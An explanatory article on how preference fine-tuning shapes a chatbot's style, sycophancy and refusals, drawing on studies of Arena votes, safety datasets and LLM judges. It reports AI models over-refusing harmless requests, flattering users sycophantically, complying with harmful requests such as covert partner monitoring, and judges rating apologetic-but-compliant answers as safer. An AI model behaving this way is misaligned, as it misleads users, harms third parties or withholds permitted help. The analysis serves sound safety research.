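# How preference fine-tuning changes a language model's style and its safety behaviour

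## How preference fine-tuning works and what it can change

In preference fine-tuning, a stage of language model training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt. Developers then adjust the model to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. This shapes much of what users notice about a chatbot's manner, including how long its answers are, how warm they sound and how readily they agree. The training usually raises the ratings of the model's answers, but it can also change which requests the model refuses. A model may become better liked and also less likely to refuse harmful requests, and ratings alone can't show when that has happened.

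A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In an invented example, a user asks how to read a partner's private messages without the partner noticing. One answer is a flat "I can't help with that." The other opens with sympathy about living with suspicion, suggests under one heading that the user talk to the partner first, and under another mentions that monitoring software exists for this and offers to help choose some. The second answer is kinder and better laid out, but it goes along with part of a request that the model should have refused. If a rater prefers it, it becomes the chosen answer and the refusal becomes the rejected one. The pair doesn't record whether the rater liked the sympathy, the headings or the offer.

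### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but does not train it to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters supplied the right name, then continued with calendar entries and other stray web text. Tülu 3, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

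Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns the form of a reply by imitating example answers. Developers don't usually stop there, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. Good example answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone, politeness and safety often have no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. So developers tend to train both tone and safety at the next stage, with the same kind of data.

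The stage after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is preference fine-tuning. SFT trains the model, token by token, towards a given text, while preference fine-tuning works on whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid. The amount of data has grown. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, while the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used around a million preference pairs.

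Preference fine-tuning is no longer always the last stage of training. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes a preference stage meant to improve reasoning, using pairs in which the rejected answer is clearly worse. Later stages don't necessarily undo the effects of the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its training and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning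 that followed.

### From a comparison to a training objective

Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

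Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An answer whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can only reveal differences in reward. A high score is only a prediction that raters would pick the answer over the alternatives, so the answer may still be unsafe or incorrect.

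In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. They usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it so that its scores make the raters' choices as likely as possible. Sympathy, layout and compliance all affect that number, and the formula does not separate their effects.

The language model then trains to raise the score without straying too far from where it began:

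$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the model after SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over the model's own answers to them. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$'s answers have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two behave identically. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization*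 that the penalty keeps the model's answers varied.

The weight on the penalty is $\beta$, so from here on **a larger $\beta$ means less change**. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $1/\beta$ as the weight instead, so a large $\beta$ in its theorems means strong optimisation.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

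$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model in the invented case has only two possible replies and starts out refusing 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the partly compliant reply one point higher than the refusal. With the same reward model throughout, compliance rises from 10% to about 15% when $\beta = 2$, about 23% when $\beta = 1$, and about 86% when $\beta = 0.25$. Real training only approximates this solution.

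Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the two rewards. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

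$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over them. The term $h(y)$ compares the new model's probability for an answer with the reference model's. A training step pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way. For the invented pair, it pushes up the probability of the whole warm answer, including the offer, and pushes down that of the refusal.

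Simple preference optimization (SimPO), from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

$|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, so $a(y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The target margin $\gamma$, a positive number, is how far the chosen answer should score above the rejected one. Part of the motivation was a mismatch in DPO, which scores answers relative to the reference model even though the trained model doesn't use the reference model when it generates text. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implied reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability, so the training pairs alone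 don't show how a model will behave.

Averaging over length also matters because longer answers have lower total probability, so a loss based on totals has to inflate the probability of long answers whenever raters prefer them. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced long, repetitive text.

SimPO's loss doesn't guarantee that a larger $\beta$ means less change, because it has no penalty for leaving the starting point and uses $\beta$ only to scale the difference between the two answers. In the SimPO experiments, a larger $\beta$ still went with less drift from the reference model, though the effect was stronger for DPO. The SimPO paper attributes the small drift to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. It concedes that without an explicit constraint keeping it near the reference model, the model could in principle reach a low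 loss and still degenerate.

### Style, helpfulness, sycophancy and safety filtering

People often say that preference training makes a model "nicer", and the word covers several different changes.

Style is how the model delivers an answer, including its length, formatting, tone, politeness and warmth. Lambert shows how a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model answered the same question after SFT and after DPO. The information is similar, but the DPO answer is longer and full of numbered points and bold labels. Lambert objects to calling this "just style" because presentation affects what a reader takes in, and that seems right. Style can still inflate a model's ratings. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a SimPO version of Google's Gemma 2 led the ordinary version by 20 points on the public leaderboard LMArena, and by 15 once the leaderboard adjusted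 for style.

Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user needed. Increasing it improves answers to ordinary requests but makes answers to harmful requests more dangerous, because the harm comes from giving the user what they asked for.

Sycophancy is affirming a user's view, work or feelings when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition, agreement with a false belief, and note that other researchers also count behaviour such as excessive praise and uncritical moral endorsement. Lambert gives an example of the broader kind from April 2025, when a user told OpenAI's GPT-4o that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". Sycophancy is different from warmth, since a model can be warm while correcting the user. It also needn't involve failing to refuse a dangerous request, as when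 a model tells someone that a dull poem is brilliant.

Safety filtering here means the chat model's own recognition and refusal of harmful requests. Many chat products also run separate moderation models, such as Llama Guard, which screen prompts and responses. Tests of these products measure both together, so if the moderation model works well, they may not show that the chat model's own filtering has weakened.

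The invented pair is hard to learn from because its two answers differ in several of these ways at once. Other answers to the same request would combine the traits differently. One could be a warm, useful refusal, such as "This sounds miserable, and I'm sorry. I won't help you read the messages in secret, but I can help you work out how to raise it." Another could be cold and compliant, giving only the name of a monitoring app.

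### Why a falling refusal rate is ambiguous

Models also refuse requests they shouldn't. This over-refusal was a common complaint about chat models in 2023. Lambert cites a model that treated a question about how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) as a request to harm a living being, and lectured the user on ethics. The developers' data guidelines set the balance between caution and usefulness, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) also affects it, so Lambert doesn't blame RLHF itself.

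When a model refuses less after preference training, it may have stopped refusing harmless requests, started helping with harmful ones, or both. A pooled refusal count can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before training, the model refuses 95 of the harmful prompts and 30 of the harmless ones, 125 in all. After training, it refuses 100 in all, but that total doesn't show how many of the refused prompts were harmful.

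| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| After: less over-refusal | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| After: weaker safety | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| After: both | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The total is the same in all three outcomes, although one is an improvement, one is a loss, and one is a trade-off that different people will judge differently. Distinguishing them requires separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts.

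Even on harmful prompts, counting refusals doesn't fully measure safety. A model can withhold the dangerous part and still say something useful, or it can apologize and then comply. The unsafe rate, which is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge marks as giving real harmful help, is a more direct measure.

Researchers found early on that being helpful conflicts with being harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for each. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of the two largely fixed this, and worked better for larger models. When they raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and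 by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Some of the early models in that project were overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to how they had gathered the data. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores very well on a harmful prompt. Their raters had also picked the *more* harmful of two answers, in order to explore the model's weaknesses, so the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others have raters choose the best answer instead.

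## What preference data reward in style and in refusals

A single vote can't show which trait of an answer won it, but researchers can partly separate the effects of formatting and compliance by comparing thousands of votes, because some pairs of answers differ in only one of the two. Researchers who have done this mostly agree that raters like structured formatting. They disagree about refusals, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the prompts and raters they studied.

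### Finding preferences without guessing them first

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start from the data rather than from a trait chosen in advance. Earlier studies mostly picked a trait, such as length or politeness, and checked whether raters liked it, a method that can't find a preference nobody thought to look for.

They run every answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 of them here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's leaves a record of how the two differ:

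$$e_\Delta = e(r_A) - e(r_B)$$

Nobody can read that record directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on it, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive when answer A shows more of a trait, negative when B does, and zero when the pair doesn't differ on it.

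The features come without names, so Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs on which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and decides, from GPT-5's description alone, which answer in each pair fits it better. The researchers discard the feature if those decisions don't correlate significantly with its values.

The votes only come in at the end. For each surviving feature $z_j$, a logistic regression predicts the vote:

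$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the answers, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how much feature $j$ shifts the vote between answers of equal length. Without the length term, the coefficient for a feature like "uses headings" would include part of the effect of length, because longer answers use headings more often.

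Movva and colleagues convert each coefficient into a change in win rate, which is answer A's chance of winning when A has more of the trait minus A's chance when answer B has more. Because the answers appear in random order, a change of −31 points means that the answer with more of the trait wins roughly 35% of the votes that aren't ties, and the other answer wins roughly 65%.

These are correlations, and they can mislead. In Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from raters in five countries, answers that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found answers that brought up the environment when users had asked for formal outfits or help building a website. The raters probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their votes could learn to penalise sustainability even on prompts about it.

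The analysis leaves out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so it mostly concerns advice, opinion, creative writing and chat. On votes from the LMArena leaderboard, the features achieve 93% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure is only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, so most of what a reward model can learn from those labels is not in the named features.

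### Refusals lose on Arena and win in safety datasets

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In these votes, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) adds 19 points for an answer. Refusing the request subtracts 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. Cautious, noncommittal framing subtracts 21 points, and avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay subtracts 14.

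The effect reverses in HH-RLHF, where an answer that engages with a violent or illegal request loses 14 points. The same analysis covers two more datasets with features about refusal: PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying safety, and the preference mixture used to train Tülu 3.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the trait | Labels favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
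| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% | Complying |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% | Complying |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% | Refusing |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% | Refusing |

Developers often pool preference datasets. If the labels in these datasets favour opposite behaviours, the standard training objective cannot represent the disagreement. The opposing labels may cancel out, or the model may mostly learn the preferences in the larger dataset.

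In HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect lose 14 points, as much as answers that go along with violence, so the dataset doesn't reward evasiveness in general. This fits the fact that many of its comparisons were about helpfulness.

Some preferences about style also vary between datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Arena and on Reddit (where the data are upvotes on human comments) but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters like an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics, that tone has the most negative effect of all the traits compared across datasets. Structured formatting and direct, on-topic answers help in almost every dataset.

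Movva and colleagues looked at the Arena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest and found models correctly refusing toxic requests, often next to an answer with unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. All four examples the paper prints are requests for fiction, mostly sexual or grotesque. Unsafe answers to these requests are a real safety problem, particularly as one of the four involves a character who is a minor, but the requests are different from ones for instructions that could hurt someone. The published figures don't show how many of the refused requests were of each kind.

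A dislike of being refused doesn't fully explain the preference for sexual content. The preference persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature, and when they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal (8.8% of the dataset). However, a separate feature for producing explicit content instead of refusing moved the win rate by only one point, so the results are less uniform than the headline figures suggest.

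Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured the refusal penalty on Arena more directly. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them and applied it to nearly 50,000 comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, which is well under half because voters can declare a tie. Technical refusals, in which the model says it lacks the ability or information to answer, won 16%. Ethical refusals won 8%, and only 4% against ordinary answers. Movva and colleagues' figure implies a much milder penalty, with refusals winning 35% of the time. Part of the gap arises because they exclude ties. Their refusal feature is probably also broader, since it's active in about twice as many pairs as contain an explicit refusal.

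Pasch found that Arena voters penalised refusals less when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and engaged with the request. Models may be refusing in the worst way, though. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 70% of the refusals it collected from a range of models gave ethical reasons and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals.

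In a controlled study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants rate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable detail, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's actual intent accounted for only 0.04%. If other raters behave the same way, a model trained on their votes will learn to soften its refusals but won't learn much about whom to refuse.

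### Flipping a thousand labels

If a developer can identify the pairs with unsafe votes, they can change those votes. Movva and colleagues tried this by training a reward model, based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on Arena votes. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones. On the safety subset it was right 8.9% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned to score wrong answers above right ones.

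The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the safety subset rose to 46.2%, while scores on the rest of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The votes came from releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small part of the data caused most of the damage to safety accuracy.

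The corrected reward model still gets more than half of the safety items wrong. The experiment tests only the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. How much a chatbot's behaviour changes also depends on its starting point and the training settings, so we can't predict from a 37-point gain on RewardBench 2 how much the unsafe rate would fall. However, Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF on Arena data harmed safety, which makes it plausible that the correction would make a chatbot safer too.

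Another worry is that flipping rewards refusal wherever the feature is strong. If some of those 1,000 refusals were unnecessary, training on the new labels would teach the model to over-refuse. The researchers checked that strong values correspond to correct refusals of toxic requests, but they report one safety score and no separate figure for harmless requests.

Movva and colleagues used the same flipped labels to recompute Arena's ranking. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer, higher-ranked models tended to lose more points, so the researchers suggested that these models refuse less often.

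### Controlling a leaderboard for style

Arena's operators had already tried to separate style from substance in their rankings. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise. Their answer, style control, is a small change to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the leaderboard. The usual version gives every model a strength $\theta$ and predicts votes from the difference. Style control adds terms for how the two answers look:

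$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 s_1 + \gamma_2 s_2 + \gamma_3 s_3 + \gamma_4 s_4\big)$$

The four style terms cover length in tokens and the number of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For length, $s_1$ is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives about 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, where it is much more noticeable.

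Suppose one model always writes answers twice as long as another's and wins 60% of their contests, excluding ties. The ordinary regression attributes this advantage entirely to strength and estimates a gap of about 0.4 between the two models' values of $\theta$. But if answers of double the length win 60% of the time across the whole site, even between models that are otherwise equal, the new regression attributes the 0.4 to length and gives the two models the same score.

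When Li and colleagues applied style control to real votes, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than the Markdown terms. Movva and colleagues found an effect of 19 points for formatting at equal length. The two results may seem to conflict because Movva and colleagues measured headings, lists and bold type as a single feature, excluded prompts with maths or code, and used later votes.

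In 2025 Arena extended its style controls to emoji and tone. It used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the operators attributed to users asking the chatbot to "roast" them. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, and Claude 3.7 rose.

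Style control has the same weakness as any regression on non-randomised data. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length can underrate a model that does this. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hope to run randomised trials.

None of these terms measures refusal, which is the more important limit for safety. Li and colleagues mention that one could add words associated with refusing, but they didn't include them. The style-controlled ranking therefore still penalises a model for votes it loses by refusing harmful requests, although the length term may offset some of the penalty because refusals are often short. A developer who uses this leaderboard to pick training settings is still selecting partly for compliance.

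### When a language model is the judge

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so developers often use language models to compare answers instead, both to test models and to label preference pairs. These judges' preferences can differ from people's.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) rewrote the judge's instructions for Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular automatic benchmark. The judge compared answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

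They also damaged the answers of the benchmark's top-scoring model in different ways. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone without changing the facts lowered it by 96%.

These results need careful interpretation, partly because the judge gave its style score and overall verdict together. A good overall impression may have raised the style score, as well as the other way round. Most models in the comparison had nearly identical safety scores, so safety can't explain much of the difference in verdicts, however much weight the judge gave it. Altering one fact is also a smaller change than rewriting a whole answer to be obnoxious. Still, few people would want a judge to penalize sarcasm so much more than a major factual error.

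Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The tests contain 152,380 items in total, and all have known correct answers. They found that models' scores from LLM judges did not correlate with their scores on these tests. A preference-tuned model's rise on an automatic leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it has become either safer or less safe.

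Judges can also mistake the style of a refusal for safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of answers to prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and changed nothing else. In one example, the altered answer apologises, declines to respond, and then supplies the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Eleven judge models then assessed whether each altered answer or its original was safer, and the correct verdict was always a tie.

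GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 points out of 100, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Haiku by 67. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R favoured the other copy by 49.

This test exaggerates the practical problem, because when two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight bias decides every comparison. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a more realistic version with answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers. The apology changed the win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the eleven judges, and by 15 at most. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. Rewording answers at greater length had little effect, which suggests that the judges' well-known preference for long answers is partly a preference for the extra content.

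LLM judges also differ from people on real refusals. A second study by Pasch, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that the judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A developer who replaces Arena votes with a judge model may therefore reverse part of the problem, going from labels that penalise justified refusals to labels that reward anything resembling one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that because models format refusals differently from compliant answers, a judge's formatting preferences can affect a safety score.

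The judges in the two experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better. Using larger models probably won't be enough, though, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the larger model in a family wasn't consistently harder to fool.

### Why some studies find that refusals hardly matter

Two studies seem to contradict the Arena results. In one, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked at what users type after a model responds. They sampled 1,000 turns each of positive feedback, negative feedback and random conversation from two collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate didn't differ meaningfully between the three groups. Liu and colleagues concluded that users complain about unsatisfactory answers more than about refusals.

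The kind of feedback can explain the result, but a difference in users can't, because the LMSYS logs come from Chatbot Arena itself. An Arena voter has to compare the refusal with another model's answer, which is often exactly what they asked for. A user in an ordinary conversation sees only the refusal, and may reword the request, change the subject or leave.

The samples are also too small to show much. A rate of 2.5% means about 25 refusals in each LMSYS group, and by a rough calculation a difference of less than 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance. The praise users gave is consistent with the votes. When Liu, Zhang and Choi read the messages that drew it, they found users thanking models for not refusing inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage a model they were trying to jailbreak.

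Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF and gave them extra information about each answer. They scored the models by AUC, the probability of ranking a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding a refusal indicator raised AUC from 0.74 to 0.76, and a toxicity score raised it to 0.80. They conclude that refusal alone isn't a strong factor in what the raters preferred.

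The refusal detector flagged 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers, which is hard to believe for a dataset full of conversational advice. It was probably picking up apologies or other common phrases. Because it flagged most answers in both groups, it can't predict much about which ones were preferred.

Even a perfect detector might have found little, because of the mix of prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal wins 70% of comparisons when the request is harmful and 20% when it's harmless. If 60% of the refusals in a dataset answer harmful requests, refusals win 50% overall (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20), and knowing only that an answer is a refusal doesn't help a reward model predict whether it wins. The raters have strong preferences about refusals in both cases, but the effects cancel. If only 10% of the refusals answer harmful requests, the same raters produce a win rate of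 25%, and they appear to dislike refusals in general. HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the effects probably cancel to some extent there.

The prompt mix can't explain everything, since Arena voters often choose the unsafe answer even when the request is plainly toxic. Who votes, and what they think they're voting on, must matter too. An Arena visitor wrote the prompt and presumably wants the answer, while the HH-RLHF raters were paid crowdworkers with less personal stake in getting one.

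Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a similar split when they studied agreement with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 on Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Most of the difference between HH-RLHF and Arena comes from ties in agreeableness. When the two answers differed, raters in both datasets picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time.

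However, there are large differences between the datasets behind these averages. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As the stakes rose from low to high, Arena's margin roughly doubled to 16.3 points, while HH-RLHF's fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to who was asked, which examples they saw and what kind of judgement they were instructed to make.

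The answers raters choose between also matter, because raters can only express a preference about something that varies. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment, two datasets whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to express diverse values. They differed mostly in content, so votes on them can't teach a model much about refusing, whatever the raters think of refusals.

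*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) modelled how LMArena users choose between safe and risky prompts and between models that may refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for the risky prompts. A stricter model's win rate on an open site therefore depends partly on what share of users' prompts are risky.

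Some developers now separate justified refusals from unjustified ones before training. *WildReward* (2026) is a reward model trained on real users' reactions. In its pipeline, a language model checks whether the chatbot refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. It marks refusals of harmful requests as correct and other refusals as false, so a user's annoyance at a justified refusal need not count against the chatbot.

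## How training amplifies a preference and shifts refusals

When a reward model scores refusals slightly below compliant answers, the effect on the chatbot may be negligible or very large, depending on how often the chatbot refused before fine-tuning and how hard developers optimise for the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived this result for sycophancy, but their central theorem holds for any behaviour with a bounded score, so it also applies to refusal. DPO can also change refusals in a way the theorem doesn't cover, because it sometimes lowers the probability of the answers it is supposed to encourage.

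### The covariance theorem

Let $g(x,y)$ score some behaviour in an answer. For sycophancy, $g$ is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight $w = e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The average of $g$ after training is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

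Subtracting the starting average and putting everything over one denominator gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

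The averages and the covariance run over the answers the starting model would give to a single prompt. As before, a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have larger weights, whatever the reason for their high scores.

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes easier to read. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of showing it, $m_1$ the average weight of the answers that do, and $m_0$ the average weight of those that don't:

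$$\text{change in probability} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is equally likely to show the behaviour or not, and is zero when it always or never does. Ideal optimisation only redistributes probability among answers the model already gives. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge regardless of the user's view should barely become more sycophantic.

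When $\beta$ is large, $w$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of the two groups. This is the mean-gap condition: under weak optimisation, a behaviour grows if the answers that show it have the higher average reward.

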